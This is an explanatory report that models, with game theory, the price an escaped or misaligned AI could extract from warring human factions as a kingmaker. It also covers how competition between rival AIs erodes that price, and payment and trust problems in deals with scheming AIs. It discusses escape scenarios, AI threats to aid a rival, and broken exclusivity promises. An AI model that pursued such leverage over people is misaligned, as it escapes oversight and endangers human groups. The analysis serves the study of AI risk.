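# What an AI ally can charge when rival AIs offer the same help

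## The factions, the AIs and what the help is worth

A kingmaker is a party whose support decides which of two rivals wins. Several writers on AI risk have described how an advanced AI with its own aims might become a kingmaker between human groups, such as two states at war or two sides in a civil conflict. A lone AI in that position could ask for a great deal, but it would presumably have to settle for less if the groups could get nearly the same help from other AIs. How much less is a question about competition between sellers, which economists have studied since the nineteenth century.

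In this report, a faction is any human group (a state, party, army or company) that wants AI help to defeat a rival. An AI supplier is whoever sets the terms of that help. In the scenario that is the AI itself, but in today's market it is the company that owns the model.

### The scenario

The researcher Carl Shulman described an early version of this scenario in a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He imagined an AI that has escaped its developers and controls its own servers. The United States and its allies lead in AI, and other powers lag behind and distrust them. The AI offers a lagging government the technology to catch up in exchange for server farms and workers to build robots. Some of that technology would bring benefits the government could check at once. The AI would also point out that if the government refuses, the leaders will pull further ahead or another government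 will take the deal.

The host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that any government would be foolish enough to accept. Shulman pointed to the rivalry among the buyers and to the fall of the Aztec empire, which small Spanish forces overthrew by leading armies made up overwhelmingly of disaffected locals, who ended up subjugated too. Patel himself added the East India Company, which sided with one Indian kingdom against another. These parallels make it believable that a faction would buy from a dangerous outsider when the alternative is losing to a neighbour, but they don't help much in estimating the price.

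*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the standard explanation for why states would want the help so badly: with no authority above them, they look to their own relative strength, and AI may transform the economic and military foundations of that strength. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, look at smaller contests, including civil wars and proxy wars. They think time pressure and scarcity could push a side into deploying AI that it has not made safe. They call this the most speculative part of their analysis, and it depends on how much speed and capability a side would lose by insisting on reliable systems.

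In Shulman's account, the AI has a strong bargaining position because it could sell its help to other factions. A faction can respond that it could get the same help from other AIs. *Making deals with early schemers* is a proposal by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for paying misaligned AIs (AIs with goals their developers did not intend) to cooperate. It makes the same point in passing, saying that the most humans should be willing to pay one such AI depends mainly on how much it can do for them and whether they could deal with other AIs instead.

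### A contest with numbers

Suppose factions A and B are fighting over a prize worth 100 to each of them. A faction has strength 1 without AI help and strength 9 with it, and its chance of winning is its share of the total strength:

chance that A wins = A's strength ÷ (A's strength + B's strength)

Serving one faction costs a supplier 2. Multiplying each chance by the prize gives what each side can expect, before it pays anyone.

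| Who has AI help | Strengths of A and B | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 and 1 | 50 | 50 |
| A only | 9 and 1 | 90 | 10 |
| B only | 1 and 9 | 10 | 90 |
| Both | 9 and 9 | 50 | 50 |

The two expectations add up to 100 in every row. The help only shifts the prize from one faction to the other, so if both buy, they end up where they started, minus what they paid. Yet each has good reason to buy, because help raises a faction's expectation from 50 to 90 if its rival has none and from 10 to 50 if its rival already has it. The help is worth 40 in either case, and a lone AI may be able to charge more than that by threatening to serve the rival instead.

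These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how much an advanced AI would multiply a faction's strength, and the proportional rule is only a convenient assumption. Patel objected that the Taliban and the Vietcong beat an opponent with far better technology. Shulman replied that the technology had been enough to destroy any fixed position, but the occupiers could not stamp out an insurgency under their ethical, legal and reputational constraints. He expected AI surveillance to be very good at that. The figure of 9 is too high if Patel is right and may be too low if Shulman is.

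The example is much less sensitive to underrating the AI's strength than to overrating it. If the strength is 99 instead of 9, the help is worth 49 instead of 40, and no strength can raise its worth past 50, because an evenly matched faction already expects half the prize. If the strength is 2, the help is worth only about 17. The example also assumes that a faction cares only about its average result. A faction that expects defeat to mean annihilation might pay much more for the same improvement in its chances.

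Five terms describe any deal over the help:

- The price is everything a faction concedes for it, such as money, computing power, freedom of action or promises about the future. A faction that hands over assets worth 12 and promises nothing further has paid 12.
- The cost is the least a supplier would accept for serving one faction. With a cost of 2, a supplier turns down an offer of 1.
- The rent is what the supplier receives above its cost. At a price of 12 and a cost of 2, the rent is 10.
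- The surplus is what the help is worth to the faction minus the supplier's cost, which is the amount the two of them have to divide. Help worth 40 at a cost of 2 leaves a surplus of 38.
- The outside option is what a party gets if it refuses the deal on offer. A faction that refuses, and has no other supplier, is left with 50 if its rival goes without help as well, and with 10 if its rival has it.

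Only the faction and its supplier share the surplus. The rival faction has no part in the bargain and loses 40. A second supplier changes none of the figures in the table, but it improves a faction's outside option, because a faction that refuses one AI can still get help from the other.

### What an AI could take as payment

Even an AI with strange goals has reason to want payment, because almost any goal gives it some use for what it could earn. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers an AI that wants only to make paperclips and so needs zinc, which humans own. The AI can steal the zinc or trade cash, effort or computing power for it. Trading is the better option for the AI if humans can credibly threaten to punish theft, and the threat is credible when punishing would hurt humans less than the harm they would otherwise suffer. Helping a faction win a war would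 be a form of effort that an AI could trade.

The detailed proposals mostly concern developers who pay their own AIs to confess to misalignment, work honestly or refrain from rebelling. A faction would instead be paying for help to win, but it could offer the same kinds of payment. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) favours money and computing power, because an AI can use them for many purposes. The AI could receive a lump sum for a single act, a wage for continuing work, or a later lump sum for work whose quality nobody can judge yet. Under Redwood Research's plan, the developer would donate to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, since an AI is not a legal person and cannot enforce a contract itself. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could establish whether the AI had kept its side of the agreement. The AI might then spend it on computing time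 to think through its own values, give it to a cause or leave it invested.

Pan (2026), in *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, sorts payments by how freely the AI can spend them and how much long-term influence they bring. The server farms and robots in Shulman's scenario rank very high on both measures. Some AIs might be content with payments that rank very low on both. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* considers an AI that wants reward, approval and its own continued existence. A faction can also give an AI authority, which is a concession whether or not anyone records it as payment. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that fragile states, short of capable people after years of fighting, may give AI systems roles in intelligence, coordination and decision-making.

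A few researchers have tried paying real models. Finlinson and West (2025), in *Making deals with AIs*, offered fourteen models a share of $100 for evidence of their own misalignment. Only two, both Google's, reported any. Gemini 2.0 Flash asked for computing resources to test itself for bias, and Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for a donation to alignment research. Finlinson and West carried out both requests. The requests are weak evidence of what the models prefer, because the prompt had suggested donations and computing credits as possible uses of the money.

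### Promises an AI may not believe

Much of what a faction can offer is a promise, and a promise is worth less to an AI that doubts it. In the running example, helping costs the AI 2. If it thinks the chance of being paid is one half, it needs a promise of at least 4 to cover that cost, and if it thinks the chance is one quarter, it needs at least 8. Pan calls the extra amount a "trust inflation", and it can grow until there is no deal that both sides would accept.

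Finnveden (2025), in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, separates two reasons for an AI to discount an offer from humans. He imagines humans offering an AI half of all future resources, with perhaps a 50% chance that they would follow through. The AI might discount the offer by another 50% because it cannot fully trust the evidence it sees. The offer is then worth 12.5% of future resources to the AI, while the humans expect to give up 25%, because they follow through only half the time. The humans' unreliability halves both amounts, but the AI's additional suspicion halves what it expects to get without reducing what the humans expect to give up.

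That calculation treats the AI as caring about resources in simple proportion. Forethought considers an AI for which each further dollar matters less, with utility 1 − e^(−0.01w) for wealth of w dollars. Suppose it has a 50% chance of seizing vast wealth by rebelling, is left with nothing if it fails, and believes with 51% confidence that humans will pay it for cooperating. A payment x wins it over if

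0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which takes about $394. If the AI trusted the humans completely, the same formula would give about $69. Doubt has multiplied the price by nearly six, although it has only halved the chance of payment. At any confidence below 50% no sum would be enough, because even unlimited money, half believed, could not beat the rebellion.

An AI has many reasons to distrust an offer of payment. Developers control nearly everything it sees, people make fake offers to AIs in tests, and the world may change radically before a distant payment is due. Even after being paid, an AI may fear that someone will take the money back. Pan favors paying soon, in a form that the AI can verify and nobody can reverse. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes a marker phrase that developers would attach only to truthful messages. Salib and Goldstein (2026) would go much further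 and give AIs the basic private-law rights that corporations have, such as the right to make contracts.

In war, a defeated faction may also have nothing left to pay with. If the AI trusts a faction completely, a promise of 20, due on victory, is worth 18 when only that faction has help and 10 when both do, because help for the rival makes victory less likely. The faction's expected payment falls by the same proportion, so this discount wastes nothing, unlike the one caused by suspicion. But two factions that offer the same sum may not be making equally good offers, and the one with the worse reputation will have to promise more.

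The faction has its own reasons to doubt that a bargain with an AI will last. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a transition in which AI becomes steadily less dependent on humans. As the AI grows more powerful, an earlier bargain becomes hard to sustain, and humans may not know how capable the AI has become. A faction that expects its ally to reopen the terms later should offer it less now.

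### Companies and AIs as sellers

Today, companies sell AI help. They set the price, decide whom their models may serve, and keep the money. Forethought calculates that the $394 in its example comes to about 1.2 cents per million tokens (the word fragments AI companies bill by), roughly 0.1% of what the leading developers charged for their best models in 2026. Even that would be a new expense for those developers. A company has to cover chips, electricity and staff, while an AI acting for itself would weigh what it gave up by helping and the risk of exposure.

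Some conclusions hold for both. A faction will pay a supplier less if another offers the same help more cheaply, and more if the other suppliers have no spare capacity or if switching mid-war would set it back. These conclusions follow from the buyer's position, so evidence from the present market applies to them fairly directly.

Other conclusions also assume that the AI has stable aims and can refuse. Otherwise it cannot threaten to serve the rival, promise exclusivity (helping one faction and turning the other away) or hold out for better terms. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein limits his bargaining analysis to AIs that have goals in conflict with human ones, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. Far weaker systems pose little threat, and far stronger ones don't need to bargain. *Dealmaking AI* adds that the AI must find the humans credible and think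 they could tell whether it had complied. Pan requires less: an AI qualifies for some kind of deal if it behaves better when offered one and is sensitive to whether the humans follow through. That may be enough for an AI to accept a deal, but negotiating the terms seems to require more.

It is also not certain who the seller would be. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* asks whether a bargain with one running copy of a model would bind the others. If not, a single model might amount to thousands of sellers.

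The best experimental evidence on refusal is mixed. Greenblatt and Fish (2025) told Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus that it was in training for an objective it disliked, and gave it a way to object. It objected 75% of the time when the objective was to dismiss animal welfare, and 85% when it was to comply with every request. The rate fell to 0.5% when the objective was removed from the prompt, so the refusals were far from random. An offer to pass its objection to Anthropic's model welfare lead raised the rates to 92% and 94%. Adding an offer of at least $2,000 to spend on the model's interests made almost no difference. Warning the model that Anthropic would respond to objections by training them away also made almost no difference, which Greenblatt thinks might mean that the model was not very coherent, or that it was following principles without weighing the consequences. Claude 3 Opus could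 refuse, then, but it did not behave as if it were bargaining for payment. Greenblatt thinks later models may care more about resources.

Pan points out that developers could train their models to turn down outside offers and reserve all dealings with the models for themselves. A faction would then have to negotiate with the developer. The AI in Shulman's scenario is free to bargain because it has already escaped and runs on servers it controls.

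## Work out the most a single AI could charge

A faction that buys the AI's help improves its own chances, which is worth 40 in the running example. The purchase may also keep the help from the faction's rival, and a lone AI can charge for that too.

Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, worked out how much a seller in this position can collect. Their opening example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for such old weapons, but both feared that other countries would get them. Ukraine agreed to give them up. In 1994 the United States provided $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million for dismantling the weapons, President Clinton added $200 million, and Russia reportedly cancelled about $900 million of debt. Ukraine did well without selling the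 weapons to anyone. The example is more an illustration than a test, though, because Ukraine had good reason to disarm anyway. By one estimate, keeping the arsenal working would have cost it over $5 billion a year.

### How the threat enters the price

The model has one seller, one indivisible object and several possible buyers. Two kinds of number describe each buyer:

- The valuation is what the buyer gains by owning the object, compared with nobody owning it.
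- The externality is what the buyer loses if a particular rival gets the object. It can differ from rival to rival.

A buyer may refuse to take part, and the seller then cannot charge it or force the object on it. In an ordinary sale, a buyer who refuses ends up where it started. Here it may end up worse off, because it still suffers if a rival buys. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996) describe this in *Strategic Nonparticipation* by saying that nobody can "escape to the moon". A buyer's outside option therefore depends on what the seller plans to do after a refusal.

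The best plan for the seller is to announce that if one buyer refuses, the object will go to the rival whom that buyer fears most. A buyer facing this threat will pay up to its valuation plus its worst externality for the object. It will also pay something if the seller merely keeps the object away from everyone. Kodritsch (2011), in *Mechanism Design in the Presence of Externalities*, describes the seller as exploiting the buyers' "worst fears". If everyone knows everyone's numbers, the most the seller can collect is

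sum of all buyers' worst externalities + max(0, largest net gain from a sale)

where the net gain from a sale is the new owner's valuation minus the losses of all the other buyers. If every possible sale would do more harm than good, the second term is zero. The seller then does best to sell nothing and charge each buyer its worst externality.

### The price in the running example

When two factions are evenly matched, the valuation (a rise from 50 to 90) and the externality (a fall from 50 to 10) are both 40, so the formula gives 40 + 40 + max(0, 40 − 40) = 80.

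The AI can collect the 80 by helping A alone. A expects 90 if it accepts the offer. If A refuses, the AI helps B and A expects 10, so A will pay up to 80. The AI could instead charge each faction 40 for staying out of the war, since each expects 50 if the AI stays out and 10 if the AI helps the other side.

An AI's help, unlike a missile, can go to both sides at once. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) extended the analysis to sellers who can serve any number of buyers. If the AI helps both factions, each expects 50 with help and 10 without it, so each again pays 40.

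| The AI helps | A pays | B pays | Cost to the AI | The AI keeps | Each faction is left with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 80 | 0 | 2 | 78 | 10 |
| Both | 40 | 40 | 4 | 76 | 10 |
| Neither | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 | 10 |

The payments come to 80 every time because the factions are dividing a fixed prize of 100, and neither will accept less than the 10 it could get by fighting alone against a helped rival. Taking 10 twice from 100 leaves 80. (A second AI that would help whichever faction the first one turned against would remove the threat that holds them down to 10.)

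The three deals differ only in what they cost the AI, so it does best by helping neither faction. That changes if the help is also useful for something besides fighting, as some of the technology in Shulman's scenario would be. Suppose this other use is worth 5 to each faction that gets the help. Each will then pay 45 when both get it, and the AI keeps 86 by helping both, compared with 80 by helping neither.

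The lone AI's price depends heavily on how strong its help is. If a faction has strength 1 without help and strength s with it, the most the AI can collect is

100 × (s − 1) ÷ (s + 1)

This is about 33 when s is 2, 80 when s is 9 and 98 when s is 99. The payments approach the whole prize as the help gets stronger.

Factions that differ in strength pay different amounts. Suppose A has strength 3 without help, B has strength 1, and either would have 9 with the AI's help. A expects 75 if the AI stays out and 25 if it helps B. B expects 25 if the AI stays out and 10 if it helps A. The AI can then charge A 50 and B 15 for staying out. The total falls to 65 because A is stronger on its own, but A pays most of it because it would lose more if the AI helped its rival.

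A faction may own much less than 80 before it wins. If it pays only on victory, A has to promise about 89 for exclusive help, since it wins nine times in ten. Under either of the other deals, each faction wins half the time and has to promise 80. The winner could just afford these sums out of a prize of 100, if the prize is something it can hand over. If the AI insists on payment in advance and each faction can raise only 30, exclusive help brings in 30 and each of the other two deals brings in 60.

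### If the AI cannot bind itself

Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can commit to the whole plan, including what it will do if someone refuses. In the running example, the threat against a refuser is credible because the AI profits by carrying it out. If A refuses, B will still pay up to 40 for help that costs the AI 2.

The promise of exclusivity is much harder to believe. Once A has paid 80 for it, B expects only 10 and would pay up to 40 for help too. The AI can make another 38 by breaking its word, which would leave A expecting 50 after paying 80. If A sees this coming, it will pay no more than 40. A promise to stay out of the war has the same weakness, since the AI could collect both fees and then sell its help anyway.

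Other sellers have this problem. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) gives the example of a patent holder who sells one licence and is then tempted to sell more, which makes the earlier ones less valuable. Buyers who expect this pay less from the start. Franchisees likewise won't pay much if the franchisor may open another branch next door.

In an ordinary market, a supplier can lose considerable profit if it cannot commit to limiting its sales. Segal considers a manufacturer with no production costs that supplies two competing firms, where the retail price is 1 minus the total quantity sold. The manufacturer would like to supply half a unit in total, for a profit of 0.25. If it cannot commit to that, it will be tempted to sell each firm a little more without the other knowing. In Rey and Tirole's analysis, it ends up supplying a third of a unit to each, and its profit falls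 to about 0.22. With ten firms, the same reasoning gives a profit of about 0.08.

The AI in the running example loses far less than the manufacturer. It serves both factions at 40 each and keeps 76, which is 4 less than the most it could have made. The manufacturer loses more because shoppers benefit from the lower price when it sells too much, and it cannot charge them for that benefit. But B gains everything A loses when the AI helps B after helping A, and the AI can charge B for that gain.

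Secret deals don't hurt the AI here either. Economists usually have to assume something about what each buyer believes the seller has agreed with the others, although *Robust Predictions for Bilateral Contracting with Externalities* (Segal and Whinston, 2003) shows how to put limits on the outcome without doing so. The running example needs no such assumption, because a faction that knows nothing about its rival's dealings will still pay 40.

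This result would not hold if the war were more destructive. If fighting between two AI-assisted factions would destroy 40 of the prize, only 60 would be left to win. Each faction would then expect 30 with help and 10 without it, so each would pay only 20, and the AI would keep 36 from serving both. It could still make 80 by staying out if the factions believed it would, so being unable to make a binding promise now costs it 44.

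Ukraine could make its promise believable by destroying the weapons, but an AI cannot destroy its ability to help as easily. It might move onto computers that one faction controls, but then it would lose much of its freedom to bargain. Rey and Tirole mention that a seller can also reassure buyers through its reputation. That works best when the seller expects to do more business later, and an AI may not have any after a war that settles everything.

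An AI that sells advice might try to favour A by taking B's money and advising B badly. *Selling Information in Competitive Environments* (Bonatti, Dahleh and colleagues, 2022) analyses a seller who knows which of two actions is correct and advises competing buyers. The seller can charge more for telling one buyer the right answer while misleading the others. But a buyer can ignore the advice or do the opposite, so the seller cannot mislead anyone too often. This limit tightens as competition between the buyers becomes fiercer. In the running example, a faction that can recognise and ignore bad advice would still have its 10.

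### If the factions refuse together

If both factions refused the AI's help, each would expect 50, instead of the 10 it is left with after paying. Both would gain from a pact to refuse, but either would gain still more by breaking it. If B keeps to the pact and the AI offers its help to A for 20, A can expect 70 after paying. B then expects 10 and will pay 40 to catch up. The AI collects 60 in total and keeps 56.

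A might hesitate if it knew that B could respond before the help had made any difference, because A would then end up with 50 minus the 20 it had paid. But the AI could help A for free and also pay it 1, which would leave A with 51 even after B had bought help too. The AI would still keep 35 once B had paid its 40. The faction that gives in last pays the most, so each has a reason to give in first.

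Genicot and Ray (2003), in *Contracts and Externalities*, study this situation with any number of buyers, where each buyer's outside option gets worse as more of the others sign. The seller first offers good terms to some buyers, then approaches the rest one at a time with terms close to their worst outside option. If the seller can return to the same buyers repeatedly, the buyers may hold out for a while, but Genicot and Ray find that they "must succumb in finite time".

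Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that the factions can't save the pact by paying each other unless one buyer values the object at least twice as much as all the harm its purchase would do to the others. In the running example, that would require a valuation of 80, but it is only 40. If nobody buys, the AI and A can both gain by making a deal. If A is about to buy for 30, B would pay the AI 35 to call it off. If the factions are paying the AI to stay out, they would both be better off agreeing to stop, which brings them back to the first case.

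The proof covers agreements that any group can abandon when it finds something better, not enforceable treaties. A could gain at most 38 by breaking the pact, if the AI sold to it at cost and B did not respond, so a certain penalty of more than 38 would deter it. Warring factions seldom have anyone who could impose such a penalty, and they would also have to detect the purchase. Jehiel and colleagues thought some cooperation between the United States and Russia over Ukraine was likely, but found it harder to imagine the United States paying possible buyers in the Middle East not to buy.

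With three or more factions, some may stay away from the AI without agreeing to. If A and B both fear C, each would pay to stop C from getting help, but would rather the other paid. A faction may also stand back so that a less dangerous rival wins. Jehiel and Moldovanu give the example of the French food company BSN, which was fighting Italy's Agnelli group for control of the mineral water company Perrier. BSN backed a takeover by Nestlé, a powerful competitor it feared less than the Agnellis.

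The seller's threats also weaken when there are very many buyers. Segal shows that if each buyer's acceptance has a small chance of getting lost, the seller can no longer make the whole outcome depend on each buyer's answer. A lone AI could therefore extract the full price more easily from two large states than from hundreds of small militias.

### If the factions can bargain

So far, the AI has named a price and the faction could only accept or refuse it. A faction that can make a counter-offer should do better. Suppose the AI deals with each faction separately, cannot promise exclusivity, and splits the surplus of 38 in each deal evenly with the faction. The price is then 21, and the AI keeps 19 from each faction, or 38 in total. This is half of what it kept when it could dictate terms. If the factions could dictate the price, they would pay 2 each and the AI would keep nothing.

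How the faction and the AI split the surplus depends largely on which of them can wait longer. A faction whose front line is collapsing is in a poor position to bargain, and so is an AI that expects its developers to find it within days.

The AI also needs to know how much each faction would pay. Jehiel and colleagues work through a case with two buyers whose valuations and externalities are private and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller's best plan brings in about 1.11 on average, compared with about 1.28 under their formula for a fully informed seller, so not knowing the buyers' numbers lowers its income by roughly 13%. The seller still earns most of the income because it comes from the buyers' fear of each other. Even a buyer with no chance of getting the object pays 3/8.

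An AI that could bind itself to help only one faction could auction its help instead of dictating a price. The winner of the auction expects 90 and the loser expects 10, so each faction would bid up to 80. Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that when two buyers compete in a sealed-bid auction, the winner pays at least the loser's valuation plus the loser's externality, which is 80 here. The AI keeps 78 after its cost. Binding exclusivity is worth only 2 to an AI that can already charge each faction 40, but 40 to one that would otherwise have to split the surplus evenly. If the factions don't believe the promise of exclusivity, the auction fails and the AI has to bargain with each one separately.

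## See what happens when identical AIs bid against each other

A lone AI can keep between 76 and 80 in the running example, because a faction that turns it down ends up with only 10. Now suppose there are two equally good AIs, X and Y. Each can help both factions at once, at a cost of 2 per faction. Each AI names a price, and the factions take the best offer. Economists call this Bertrand competition, after Joseph Bertrand, who described it in 1883.

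### How the price falls to cost

A faction will pay up to 40 for help, whether or not its rival has any. Suppose both AIs charge 40, and each gets one customer and keeps 38. If Y lowers its price to 39, both factions will buy from Y, which will keep 74 while X gets nothing. X can win them back by charging 38, Y can respond with 37, and so on.

| Price both AIs ask | Each keeps if they split the factions | One keeps if it asks 1 less and serves both |
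|---|---|---|
| 40 | 38 | 74 |
| 20 | 18 | 34 |
| 10 | 8 | 14 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 |

At any price above 2, a small enough cut nearly doubles an AI's income, because it brings in the second faction. The undercutting stops at 2, because an AI that asked for less would lose money and one that asked for more would have no customers.

Both factions buy at that price. Each expects 50 from the war and pays 2, which leaves it with 48. The AIs only cover their costs, so their rent is zero. The factions now keep the 76 that a lone AI serving both would have earned in rent. Both would still be slightly better off with no AI, but either one would do worse if it alone stopped buying.

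In this model, the price falls when a second AI offers the same help, but adding a third or even a tenth would not lower it any further.

If the AIs' costs differ, the one with the lower cost keeps the difference. Suppose X's cost of helping a faction is 2 and Y's is 5. X can charge just under 5 and keep almost 3 from each faction. *Exclusive Dealing* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1998) derives the same rule for two manufacturers that bid to be a shop's only supplier. The winner keeps the surplus it could create with the shop minus the surplus its rival could create. With equal costs, X and Y could each create a surplus of 38 with a faction, so the winner keeps nothing. If the shop can stock both products, each manufacturer earns the amount by which total profit would fall if it disappeared. With equal costs, that amount is also zero for X, since Y could replace it completely.

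The second AI therefore earns nothing, although its presence is worth 38 to each faction. If Y has to spend anything to prepare for the war, it could never earn the money back at a price of 2, so it would stay away and X would be the only AI again. The factions would have good reason to pay Y's expenses, but each would prefer the other to do it, because both benefit from a price war between the AIs.

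### Why the first AI's threat stops working

A lone AI's price depends on the threat that a faction that refuses its help will have to face a helped rival without any, whether the AI ends up helping one faction, both or neither. But once Y offers help at 2, a faction that refuses X can buy from Y instead and expect 48.

X can still promise A that it will turn B away, but B will then go to Y. A's chance of winning stays at one half, so the promise is worth nothing to A. A also won't pay X to stay out of the war, because Y would help B anyway. If X offers to help both factions, neither will pay more than 2.

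This holds even if X can commit perfectly to any promise or threat. Y only has to prefer a small profit to none, and it needs no goodwill towards the factions.

The result depends on five assumptions:

- The AIs are of the same quality. If A's chances were better with X than with Y, X could charge A for the difference.
- Each AI has spare capacity. If Y could help only one faction, the other would have to deal with X alone.
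- Switching is free. If A already relied on X and would lose 10 by moving to Y, X could charge about 10 more than Y.
- The AIs set their prices once. If they expected to compete again, each might leave the other's customers alone to avoid a price war.
- Everyone can see the offers. A faction that doesn't know Y's price can't use it against X, and an AI could hide part of what it takes.

### Can a faction buy up all the AIs?

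A would do much better if B had no help, so it might pay both AIs to turn B away. The following calculation is an inference from the running example and not a published result.

If both AIs refuse to help B, A expects 90 instead of 50, so it can pay up to 40 for the refusals, or 20 per AI. B would also pay up to 40 to get help, and it needs only one AI. An AI that can earn 20 by refusing B will help B for anything over 22, which replaces A's 20 and covers the cost of 2. B can afford that, so A can't get both AIs to refuse.

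With n AIs, A can offer each of them at most 40/n, and B has to pay 40/n + 2 to keep one.

| Number of AIs | Most A can offer each to refuse B | What B must pay to keep one | Is it worth it to B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 42 | No |
| 2 | 20 | 22 | Yes |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | Yes |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | Yes |

*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) studies a war with the same structure, in which a defender must hold every front and an attacker needs to break through only one. With many fronts, the defender's expected payoff drops to zero, even if each front is easier to defend than to attack, and the defender sometimes surrenders without fighting. A is like the defender because it has to keep every AI.

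A's failed attempt can still make help more expensive. With two AIs, B may have to pay 22 instead of 2, and the AI that serves it then earns a rent of 20. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, illustrate this with Klor's, an appliance store that accused its rival Broadway-Hale of getting manufacturers to cut it off. They imagine that Broadway-Hale offers manufacturers $50 for each appliance they don't sell to Klor's. A manufacturer that used to charge Klor's $200 would then want at least $250. Klor's can keep its supplies by paying more, but that makes it harder for Klor's to compete.

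The price rises by at most 20, and only if A makes an offer it would probably regret. If A pays each AI to refuse B, regardless of what the other does, B can buy one of them for just over 22, and A will have wasted 20 on the other. A could avoid this by paying only if both AIs refuse. But X would then get nothing from A if Y sold to B, so X would want to sell first. B could offer slightly more than 2 to whichever AI accepted first, and the price would hardly rise.

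A has a better chance if it can sign up one AI before B notices. X expects no profit from competing with Y, so it might accept a payment of 1 from A to promise to refuse B. B then depends on Y. B can offer Y at most 40, which would leave Y with 38 after its cost, so A can buy Y's refusal for slightly more than 38. A has then spent a little over 39 to gain 40, and nearly all of the benefit has gone to Y. Even if A stops after signing X, Y can charge B up to 40 as its only remaining supplier.

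B could have prevented this if it had seen A's first offer. Losing X would cost B 38 in the end, while A could not pay X more than about 2 and still afford Y. A also needs X to keep its promise. Once X has taken A's money, it is tempted to sell to B for far more, just as a lone AI is tempted to break a promise of exclusivity.

### When buying refusals does work

Some companies have paid suppliers to refuse to sell to their rivals. Alcoa, the American aluminium producer, reportedly got power companies to promise not to sell electricity to other aluminium makers. Some of these power companies sold no electricity to Alcoa itself. Krattenmaker and Salop call such a promise a "naked" exclusionary right, because the buyer gets nothing except its rivals' exclusion.

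They expect the excluding company to win the bidding in many ordinary markets, because part of its gain comes from consumers, who don't bid. In their example, a company gains 100 by shutting out its rivals, the rivals lose 50 and consumers lose 75. The rivals will bid no more than 50 to stay in the market, so the company can outbid them.

The running example has no consumers to exploit. A gains 40 and B loses 40, so A has no more reason to bid than B, and A has to divide its money among all the AIs. B is like an airline that must have a gate at an airport or leave the market. Krattenmaker and Salop point out that such an airline would pay up to the value of all its future profits for a gate.

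A would have an advantage if it had more at stake. If winning were worth 200 to A and still 100 to B, A would gain 80 by leaving B without help. It could offer two AIs 40 each, while B could leave an AI with no more than 38 after its cost, so A could outbid B for both. This might happen if the winner could go on to take resources from people outside the war.

A poor rival is also easier to shut out. If B can raise only 15, it can leave an AI with at most 13. A could then buy two refusals for a little over 26, or three for a little over 39. B's defence therefore depends on what it can pay or credibly promise, as well as how much it stands to lose.

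*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) shows how a seller can sometimes keep a rival out of a market for very little money. In the model, an established seller asks its customers to promise not to buy from a new rival. There are 100 customers, and the rival needs at least 15 to operate efficiently, so the seller has to sign up 86. A customer who expects the others to sign also expects the rival to stay away, and so loses nothing by signing. All 100 may therefore sign without being paid, although they would all be better off if they all refused.

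The seller can also approach the customers one at a time. Suppose it needs 90 signatures, earns 10 from each of the 100 customers if the rival stays away, and would have to pay a customer 14 to make up for the loss of competition. Buying 90 signatures at that price would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 it would earn. But if it bought the first 70 for 980, everyone could see that it would gain by buying the other 20 it needs. No single customer could then stop the plan, so the remaining 30 would sign for nothing. Once customers foresee this, even the first 70 have no reason to hold out for payment.

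This depends on the rival needing many customers. If the rival can survive with just one, any customer who refuses to sign can bring it into the market, and Rasmusen and colleagues find that the seller then can't afford to exclude it. B is in this strong position when one AI can give it all the help it needs. Replying to later work on their model, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) maintained that buying exclusion is normally too expensive to be profitable and works only under limited conditions, including a minimum scale of operation.

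B's position would be weaker if it needed several AIs at once. Suppose there are ten AIs and B needs five of them to match A. A has to sign up only six, so it can offer each nearly 7 instead of 4. A may not need to pay that much, because an AI that expects six others to sign can't save B by refusing. Such an AI gains nothing by holding out and may accept very little.

Communication makes cheap exclusion harder. *Naked Exclusion: An Experimental Study of Contracts with Externalities* had buyers choose whether to sign with an established seller. The seller excluded its rival when the buyers failed to coordinate, but exclusive contracts were less effective when the buyers could talk first, even though nothing they said was binding. AIs that could talk to each other might likewise refuse A's low offers, though they could also use the talks to keep their prices up.

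An AI might seek exclusivity for its own reasons. Bernheim and Whinston find that bidding leads to whichever arrangement is best for the manufacturers and the shop together. They also find that exclusivity can benefit this group by taking profit from someone outside the bidding. In one of their models, a second shop opens later. If the first shop deals with only one manufacturer, the other may never earn enough to justify investing in production. The second shop then has only one possible supplier and must pay more.

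Something similar could happen to a faction that enters the contest late. Suppose Y can't keep running without A's business. Before B starts looking for help, X could give A free help and pay it 30 in return for a promise never to deal with Y. Y then shuts down, though B would have paid to keep it running if anyone had asked in time. X later charges B 40. After paying A and covering its costs of 4, X keeps 6, while A has 80 and B has 10.

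### Fleeing from one superintelligence to another

The nearest published argument about rival AIs is in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025). Thompson imagines several AIs like the zinc-seeking one described earlier, but each dominates its own area and is too powerful for any government to punish. An AI can steal all the zinc it finds, or it can "skim" by taking a smaller share in each period. If it steals, humans permanently move part of their production to a rival AI's area.

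The AI's choice depends on how much it cares about the future. It gets S in the period when it steals everything, and only s in each later period. If it skims, it gets T in every period, where T is less than S but more than s. Skimming is the better choice if

δ ≥ (S − T) ÷ (S − s)

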